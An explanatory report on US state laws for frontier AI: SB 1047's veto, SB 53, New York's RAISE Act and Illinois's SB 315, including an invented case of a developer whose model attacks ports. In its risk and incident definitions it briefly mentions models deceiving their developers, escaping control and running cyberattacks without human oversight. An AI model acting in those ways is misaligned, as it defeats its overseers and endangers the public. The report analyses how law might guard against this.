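# Transparency and whistleblower laws for frontier AI after the veto of SB 1047

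## Legal tools for binding AI developers

Since 2024, American legislators have tried to regulate the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first attempt, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, and would have let the state sue them for heavy penalties. Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. These state laws mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In Congress, members of both parties have backed a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers.

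The legal tools in these bills, from least to most demanding for developers, are a duty to disclose, whistleblower protection, outside audits, a duty to act safely, and liability for harm. The effect of each depends on how a state enacts it and which companies and harms the statute covers.

### How a bill becomes law

A California bill needs a majority in both houses of the legislature. The governor then normally has 12 days to sign or veto it, as the California State Capitol Museum explains in *Life Cycle of a Bill*, but has 30 days at some times of year. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law without a signature, according to the California Department of General Services' *Bills (AB/SB)*. After a veto, the legislature has 60 days to override the governor by a two-thirds vote in both houses.

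Nearly all of the 189 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds support, enough to override a veto, CalMatters (2024) reported. Yet the legislature last overrode a veto in 1979. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several Californian universities, told CalMatters that legislators hold back out of party loyalty and fear, because a governor who loses an override tends to veto more bills from the members who voted for it. In practice a Californian veto is final, so a sponsor who still wants a law has to write one that the governor will sign.

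In New York, the Senate and Assembly must pass the same text. According to a New York State Senate guide, the governor has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill while the legislature is in session, and the bill becomes law if the governor does nothing. When the legislature is out of session, the governor has 30 days, and a bill left unsigned dies (a "pocket veto"). Two-thirds of each house can override a veto here too. These periods begin when the legislature sends the bill to the governor, which can be months after the vote, as Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed* explains.

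Those months leave room for bargaining, which often ends in a chapter amendment, where the governor signs the bill and the legislature then passes changes that both sides have already agreed on. Big I New York's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (2025) describes the practice as a remedy for a governor's objections to parts of a bill, but the changes can be much broader. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole article that the legislature had voted for with a new one, effective January 2027.

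All state laws are subject to preemption by federal law. A valid federal statute defeats a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject without supplying rules of its own. Preemption can therefore mean either a national standard or no standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* noted that differences between the New York and California bills had raised concerns about a patchwork of duties for developers operating nationally. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, and itself overrides newer city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

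### Which developers, and which harms

California, New York and Illinois define frontier models and their developers in nearly identical terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training that adjust an existing model. A computing cluster performing 10^20 operations a second, the capacity at which SB 1047 would have regulated clusters, would reach that threshold in just under twelve days. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest obligations.

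Legislators set thresholds by the number of operations used in training because nobody can measure a model's dangers before the model exists. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of SB 53, reasoned that AI progress comes mostly from scaling, so frontier models are generally the ones that took the most computation to train. A developer also knows roughly how much computation it will buy, and therefore whether the law will apply. The revenue threshold puts the costly duties on companies that can afford them, and the findings at the head of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, include the aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

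Neither the computation threshold nor the revenue threshold measures danger, and both will become outdated. The Assembly committee acknowledged that more efficient training may lower the computation needed for a model capable of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act uses a default threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue would fall outside the top tier, unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Smaller frontier developers must produce a short report on each new model and report incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers.

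These laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

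The definition does not cover deepfakes, bias, privacy violations or lost jobs as such, though the Assembly committee listed them among the harms that AI had already caused. Many small frauds do not add up to a single incident, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The last exclusion reflects the idea of marginal risk. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended this approach, in which policymakers ask what a model adds to the dangers of older technology such as search engines.

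The least obvious gap is that, although expert help with a weapon counts, expert help with a cyberattack does not unless the model runs the attack with no meaningful human supervision. SB 1047 was broader. It covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if the attack caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

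### The tools, from disclosure to liability

**A duty to disclose** applies to the developer, mostly before any harm occurs. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments in a transparency report when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

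Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer largely decides what its framework contains. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 found that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

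**Whistleblower protection** depends on an employee choosing to speak, and it applies once the employer tries to prevent or punish that. California already protected workers who report a breach of law, but a dangerous decision about an AI model may not break any law. SB 53 therefore also protects covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own lawsuit and, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), may recover damages and legal fees.

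A third-party audit is a check by someone outside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that without one, enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

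Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the statute, which includes following its own framework. An honest auditor could therefore pass a developer whose framework was weak. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer that skips the audit risks the same fines as one that fails to disclose.

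**A safety duty** regulates conduct directly. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and similar disasters. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the duty before any harm occurred. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, and the court could also have awarded damages. In judging reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with other developers' plans. No single factor would have been decisive, so a developer could have followed its plan fully and still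 been found in violation.

**Liability for harm** applies only after somebody has suffered a loss, and the victim usually brings the claim. It needs no AI statute. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the state's general negligence rule, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Damages depend on the size of the loss and are not capped at $1 million. SB 53 does not change these existing rights and gives victims no new ones. New York and Illinois also preserve existing remedies but bar private lawsuits for violations of their new acts.

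### An invented case

Larkmoor is a fictional Californian developer with $2 billion in annual revenue. It has spent $400 million on computing power to train a model, using 3 × 10^26 operations. In March, two members of its testing team write to their manager that the model can break into corporate networks and spread through them unaided, and that its safeguards can be bypassed with a few hours' effort. Larkmoor releases the model in April and dismisses one of the testers in May. In June, a criminal gang uses the model to attack a group of ports and leaves it running over a weekend. The attack wrecks control systems and wipes records at a cost of $1.4 billion, but nobody is hurt.

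Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, Larkmoor would already have published a framework describing how it tests for dangerous abilities and, in April, a summary of the results. If that summary hid the testers' result, the company may have made a materially misleading statement. The law would not have stopped the release unless the framework contained a promise to hold back such a model. In June, the company would have 15 days to report the attack. If the attorney general proved a misleading statement, a violation of the framework and a late report, the fines could total $3 million, about 0.2 percent of the damage.

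Even that assumes the attack counts as an incident under SB 53. Larkmoor's lawyers would argue that the gang provided meaningful human supervision by choosing the target and giving the orders. If the gang had steered the model at every step, the argument would probably succeed, and Larkmoor would have had no incident to report.

The testers are covered employees, since assessing such risks is their job, and a warning to a manager is a protected disclosure. Either tester could also have gone to the attorney general in March, though SB 53 gives that office no power to block a release. The dismissed tester could sue. If the tester shows that the warning probably contributed to the dismissal, Larkmoor must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. A salesperson who had overheard the testers and reported the danger would have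 to rely on the older law that protects reports of illegality.

An auditor with access to internal records might have found the March memo and asked what the managers did about it. But an annual audit could have come too late, since only weeks separated the warning from the release. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that audit findings may become evidence in enforcement actions and litigation, so after the attack, a report that recorded ignored warnings would be damaging to Larkmoor.

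Under a safety duty like SB 1047's, the memo would have changed the April decision, because Larkmoor would have had to repair the safeguards or show why the remaining risk was reasonable. A tip from a tester could have led the attorney general to seek a court order. After the attack, a first penalty could reach $40 million, plus damages. Larkmoor could cite its testing as proof of care, but the state would reply that the tests had worked and the managers had ignored the results.

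The port operators could sue for negligence even without a frontier AI law. They would have to prove that Larkmoor failed to take ordinary care and that this caused their losses. Larkmoor would blame the gang and perhaps the ports' own security, but it could not argue that the model caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a 2025 California law, bars that defense for any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system, as Latham & Watkins note. If the operators won, their claim would be for the full $1.4 billion, but what they collected would depend on Larkmoor's assets and insurance.

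## SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. Legislators amended the bill ten times, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, so some objections concern wording that never reached the governor. The version sent to the governor is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

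### What the final text required

The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Coverage did not depend on the developer's revenue. By 2027 a state agency would have begun resetting the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar minimums, fixed in the statute, would have changed only with inflation.

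Many of the duties would have begun before training. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. A company that published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, would not have had to recall copies that other people had downloaded.

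The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the frontier AI framework. It had to describe the tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The developer had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

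Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests so that others could repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally beyond training and evaluation.

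From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody had yet misused them.

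The Government Operations Agency would have written the new computing thresholds, binding rules for auditors and non-binding safety guidance, all subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five of the board's members, including one from industry and one from the open-source community, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. Neither body could have licensed a model or blocked its release.

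The bill would have required companies that ran large computing clusters to record who was buying enough capacity to train a covered model, how the customer paid and what it wanted the computing for. They would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to cut off its access. Fines for cluster operators would have started at $50,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

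Under the bill, employees could report to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was violating its requirements or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They could report such a risk even if the model was below the size thresholds, and even if the employer had broken no law. The bill counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks as employees.

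### What "liability" meant

The Los Angeles Times (2024), in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, wrote that the attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. That description omits the main condition, which was that the state would have had to prove that the developer had violated the act. Some remedies would not have required proof of harm.

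| Remedy | Who could seek it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of up to 10% of the training run's computing cost, or 30% for a later violation | Attorney general | A violation from 2026 onwards that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Court order | Attorney general | Any violation, including before harm |
| Damages, including punitive damages | Attorney general | A violation; punitive damages under the state's ordinary rules |
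| Court order against retaliation or gagging | The employee | A violation of the whistleblower provisions |
| Damages for negligence | Anyone harmed | Under existing law, which the bill left in place |

A violation that led to one injury could in principle have triggered a penalty, because the harm did not have to be a "critical harm". For the cheapest covered model, which would have cost just over $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million. Damages had no such limit, though the bill did not specify whose losses they would cover.

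The bill's main standard was reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell stressed in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) that the bill did not make companies strictly liable, which would have meant paying for a catastrophe however careful they had been. The ban on release was less clear, because it depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed and did not mention how much care the developer had taken. A careful company that misjudged its model might therefore have breached the ban, although a court would probably have treated its testing as strong evidence that the risk had been reasonable.

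The bill gave victims no express right to sue under it but did not expressly bar them from doing so. Their realistic route was an ordinary negligence claim, which the bill could have helped indirectly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, read the bill as clarifying existing law so that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and the quality of their protocols would affect the outcome. The bill would not have let developers use contracts to shift their liability under it to customers.

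### The August amendments and the votes

The most important changes came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11–3 with amendments. Nathan Calvin listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent risk, and removed the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They also eliminated a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency.

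The required standard also changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The older phrase suggested that a developer had to be confident its model was safe. Under the new one, a developer had to act as a reasonable person would, and could cite its testing in its defense.

Two changes responded to open-source developers, who publish models for others to download and modify. The first exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model from the bill's duties. The second made clear that an original developer was responsible only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm, so it would not be responsible for harm a criminal could have done without the model.

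These changes helped people who adapt open models more than the companies that release the largest ones. A company's protocol still had to address what could happen after others modified its model, including by removing its safeguards. A company cannot fix or withdraw weights once it has published them, so it would have had to address these risks before release.

The amendments did not reduce opposition in the legislature. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists seven Democrats and nine Republicans voting no in the Assembly, and two Republicans voting yes. Other published counts of the Assembly vote differ. Ghaffary (2024), for Bloomberg, gave an early count of 41–9, and *Senator Wiener's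 Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives 49–15.

Overriding a veto requires 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly. SB 1047 had passed there with six fewer, though most of the bills Newsom vetoed that year had received enough. Wiener would have had to win over opponents or some of the 15 members who had not voted.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters argued that the bill required little of companies that already claimed to be careful. Major developers had promised the White House and foreign governments to test their models for dangerous abilities, and Wiener said the bill would put those promises into law, LAist reported. Bengio and colleagues called it "the bare minimum" because it required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. They stressed the whistleblower protections, citing employees' accounts of reckless development.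 The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a group of Hollywood performers and directors also urged Newsom to sign.

Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and judged that the August version met its requests about halfway. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign.

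Anthropic saw the bill's main benefit as requiring every large developer to adopt a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, since nothing then stopped companies from misleading the public about their tests. It also welcomed the link between a protocol's quality and liability. It warned that disclosure alone might let companies publish very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

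Anthropic still worried about enforcement before any harm occurred. The attorney general could have sought a court order over any part of the act, and auditors would have had to judge compliance with the open-ended duty of reasonable care. Calvin replied that California judges grant court orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Anthropic also disliked the checks on cloud customers, the short reporting deadline and whistleblower protections that it considered open to abuse. It thought all these burdens would be manageable if the state showed restraint. It wrote that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its backers had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

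OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill outright. OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and oversight to a state board. It did not say that the testing or the protocol would be unworkable.

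Bengio and colleagues had already answered the warning that developers would leave California. The bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its office to Texas. It would have had to leave the Californian market, and Bengio and colleagues thought it absurd to expect that of companies this large.

Google and Meta also objected in letters to Wiener. According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, Meta's main objection was that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to developing and deploying AI. Meta had a particular interest in the bill because it published the weights of its largest models. Venture investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, also campaigned against the bill. Bengio and colleagues reported that some investors dismissed its premises as science fiction, and replied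 that if the risks were imaginary, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would still have had to pay for the audits, paperwork and legal advice, which weakens this reply.

Opposition from Democrats in Congress probably carried the most weight with Governor Newsom, a fellow Democrat. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter of 7 August, warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, eight Californian members, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also came out against it. The amended text appeared only on 19 August, so both letters addressed a harsher bill than the one Newsom received. The U.S. Chamber of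 Commerce, which represents business, cited Lofgren and Khanna in its own letter urging a veto.

### The veto message

The legislature sent Newsom the bill on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size, ignored how people used them, and lacked a basis in evidence.

Newsom first objected that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. The premise is reasonable. A small model built for designing molecules could in theory help a weapon-maker more than a large chatbot could, and SB 1047's $100 million minimum training cost would have excluded it even after the state agency had updated the computing threshold.

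A year later, however, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same limitation. Its threshold is again 10^26 operations, so it still excludes small specialised models. It drops the $100 million cost test, which may bring in more models as computing gets cheaper. Its main duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold, so a well-funded start-up with no sales would have had to meet all of SB 1047's requirements but is exempt from most of SB 53's.

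The evidence for the objection had grown by then. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among modern frontier models, though outside estimates put its training far below 10^26 operations. The yearly advice on SB 53's definitions may include proposed criteria based on what models can do, but only SB 1047 would have let an agency change the computing threshold by regulation. SB 1047 would also have protected employees who warned about dangerous models of any size.

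Newsom's best defence is that a law banning unreasonably dangerous releases may lead people to think the state has the danger under control, while a law requiring companies to publish their plans gives them less reason to think so. On that reading, the trouble with SB 1047 was the strength of its duties, but his message attributed it to which models the bill covered. His objection to selecting models by size also conflicts with his wish to protect innovation, since the obvious remedy would have been to regulate smaller developers as well.

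His second criticism was that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. The bill's duties did apply to a model regardless of its use, but they concerned only critical harm. The bill set no standards for individual tasks such as drafting an email, and a developer would have assessed the model as a whole.

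Regulating by use makes sense for a system that screens job applicants or approves loans. It suits the harms SB 1047 covered less well, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot, which few people would classify as a high-risk setting. Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not distinguish between uses.

Third, Newsom objected that the bill did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. The bill's findings did cite no evidence for their claim that AI might help to create weapons. His point about keeping pace was less fair, because the agency would have revised thresholds, audit rules and guidance every year. The guidance and audit rules also had to be consistent with the work of the federal AI Safety Institute, which Newsom praised in the same message. Zvi Mowshowitz,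 who annotated the message line by line in the newsletter thezvi, thought that the required safeguards mostly came down to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That kind of rule adapts easily because companies can revise their own policies, but his summary leaves out the bill's ban on unreasonable risk.

Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state needed proactive guardrails and clear, enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors." He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence. He asked a group of outside experts to supply that evidence.

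The veto message does not criticize the audits, the whistleblower protections, the penalties or the attorney general's power to sue. It mentions the Board of Frontier Models only to describe it.

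## How SB 53 was written, September 2024 to September 2025

As soon as he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and asked it for the evidence he thought the bill lacked. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The group endorsed no bill, but three weeks later Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its advice, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

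### The working group's report

Some of the group's most striking evidence came from the developers. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was good enough at hacking to pass an early-warning threshold, and that a revision within months might cut the cost of serious cyberattacks tenfold. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, includes both passages. The group concluded that the evidence for such risks had grown in the three months since its draft. But both companies were forecasting what later models might do, and no law gave the state a way to check their forecasts.

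The group based its argument for compulsory disclosure partly on history. Tobacco companies had known that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it, so governments made policy without the best information available. In the group's view, AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do. The comparison is imperfect because Google and OpenAI had published their warnings voluntarily. But they could have stopped at any time, and a developer with worse results would have had more reason to withhold them.

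Disclosure also offered a way around the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on limited evidence may impose rules that prove useless, while one that waits for better evidence may be unprepared when a dangerous ability appears suddenly. The Assembly committee used this dilemma to frame the whole bill. A duty to publish test results is a small burden for a careful company and produces the evidence that a later, stricter law would need, but it does not prevent harm that occurs before that evidence is available.

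The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It wanted developers to explain which risks their models posed, what they were doing about them, and why they believed a model was safe enough to release. It also wanted outsiders to check, because a developer can disclose only what it knows, and the group doubted that developers alone could fully understand such a new technology. It cited the energy industry, whose own simulations had predicted harms from its products. The group argued that if independent experts had seen that work, they could have helped governments act sooner.

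According to the group, outside evaluators have three advantages over a company's staff and paid contractors. There are potentially thousands of them, their backgrounds are more varied, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. The group also expected companies to benefit, since a developer whose practices passed an outside check might face less legal risk. People who commented on the draft were less confident, pointing out that AI evaluation was a young field without agreed standards and that evaluators often could not get access to the models.

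To track harm after release, the group recommended a reporting system like those governments use in other fields to collect reports of medical complications, equipment failures and near misses. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The group thought this combination would yield the most evidence, which regulators and companies could use to fix problems together.

The group's advice on which companies to regulate was the hardest to turn into law. The group thought computing power works best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. It warned against generic tests of a company's size, which might miss a small company such as DeepSeek that can build an influential and possibly risky model, and might catch a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. It also advised legislators to make thresholds easy to change,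 including both the numbers and what they measure.

### A whistleblower bill becomes a disclosure bill

Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, long before the group finished. By the spring it consisted of two parts of SB 1047 that had caused little controversy. One protected employees who reported grave risks. The other was CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that academics and start-ups could use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, uses figures from the Washington Post to illustrate the problem CalCompute was meant to solve. Meta was aiming to buy 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's main language-processing group had 68.

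The April bill applied to anyone who had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. It did not require developers to publish safety plans, test results or anything else about their models. The Judiciary Committee received no timely letters of opposition. On 28 May the Senate passed the bill 37–0, with three members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Later committee analyses still print the 37–0 Senate vote at the top, beside versions of the bill that the Senate had not yet considered. No senator voted against protecting whistleblowers or planning a computing cluster, but the vote doesn't show whether senators supported the disclosure duties, which Wiener added six weeks later, on 8 July.

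The July amendments required the largest developers to publish a safety and security protocol "in specific detail", which the final law renamed a frontier AI framework. With each new model, a developer would have to publish the results of its risk assessments and, if the release would pose a catastrophic risk, explain why it was going ahead. It would also have to publish assessments of the risks from models it used only internally, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Wiener's office called the bill "a work in progress" and promised to refine it with all interested parties.

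The Assembly's privacy committee then made the bill stricter in most respects. On 16 July it voted 10–0 for a version with these changes, all of which Wiener had accepted:

- Developers would publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and say what they would do when a model reached one.
- The first time a model crossed such a threshold, the developer would have to report it to the state as a critical safety incident.
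- A catastrophe would mean more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100.
- Developers would disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to.
- An independent auditor would check each large developer every year from 2030.
- Penalties would depend on how dangerous a violation was and whether the developer had known about it.

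The committee also added the 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers, reasoning that the police could respond to an emergency faster than the attorney general. But it narrowed the bill to spare start-ups, exempting companies with revenue of $100 million or less, a figure Anthropic had used in its own proposal for transparency rules earlier that month.

Audits were the committee's main addition. The committee wrote that expecting developers to assess themselves honestly would be like letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that there were too few qualified auditors, which is why it chose 2030 as the start date, and argued that the state should help create a market for audits by guaranteeing demand. It also noted that the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed, already included audits.

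### What the legislature cut

The audit requirement lasted less than two months. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state, sent SB 53 forward with amendments on 29 August, and the Assembly amended the text on 2 September and again on 5 September. The 5 September changes were large enough that the bill had to go back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which published a list of the removed provisions without separating the changes of 2 September from those of 5 September. The table compares the July text with the law that Newsom signed.

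| Subject | July text | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million, counting affiliates |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation | $1 million for any violation |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends summaries to the state in confidence |
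| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceiving its developer, outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Model crossing a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
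| Power to redefine which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature only, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Models covered by the disclosure duties | Any general-purpose model from a large developer, unless its protocol excluded the model as low-risk | Only models above 10^26 operations |

The final law cut the maximum penalty for the worst repeat offenders from $10 million to $1 million but raised it for less serious violations. The July text reserved the $10 million limit for a company that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. The limit for a first offence of that kind was $1 million. For less serious violations the limits were $100,000 or $10,000, and a company that published a document late could avoid a first fine by correcting the mistake within 30 days. The final law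 has a single limit of $1 million, requires the court to consider severity, and drops the grace period. A company that files a report late can therefore be fined up to a hundred times the old maximum.

The new incident definitions matter more because they determine what the state finds out and when. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it unless someone was hurt as a result. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. The July text would also have counted some warnings as incidents in themselves. In the invented case of Larkmoor, testers found in March that the model could break into corporate networks unaided. If the company had named that ability as a danger threshold, the July text would have required it to tell the attorney general within 15 days, before the April release.

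Larkmoor's lawyers would also have lost their best argument about the June attack, because the July text counted a model's help with a cyberattack as a dangerous ability whether or not people were directing it. The July text added together the damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so thousands of connected frauds could have amounted to a catastrophe, which they cannot under the final law.

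Removing the audits also removed a check on vague promises. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had followed its protocol, and would have listed any passages too unclear to judge. The final law gives nobody the task of identifying unclear passages, and it dropped the requirement to describe things "in specific detail". A developer can still be penalized for breaking a precise promise, so it has a reason to make fewer of them.

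Even the introductory findings became milder. The July version cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the final version says "there is concern" that such systems could have capabilities that pose them. The wording has no legal effect, but the change is odd because the bill followed a veto over evidence, and especially because the governor's own experts had just concluded that the evidence was growing.

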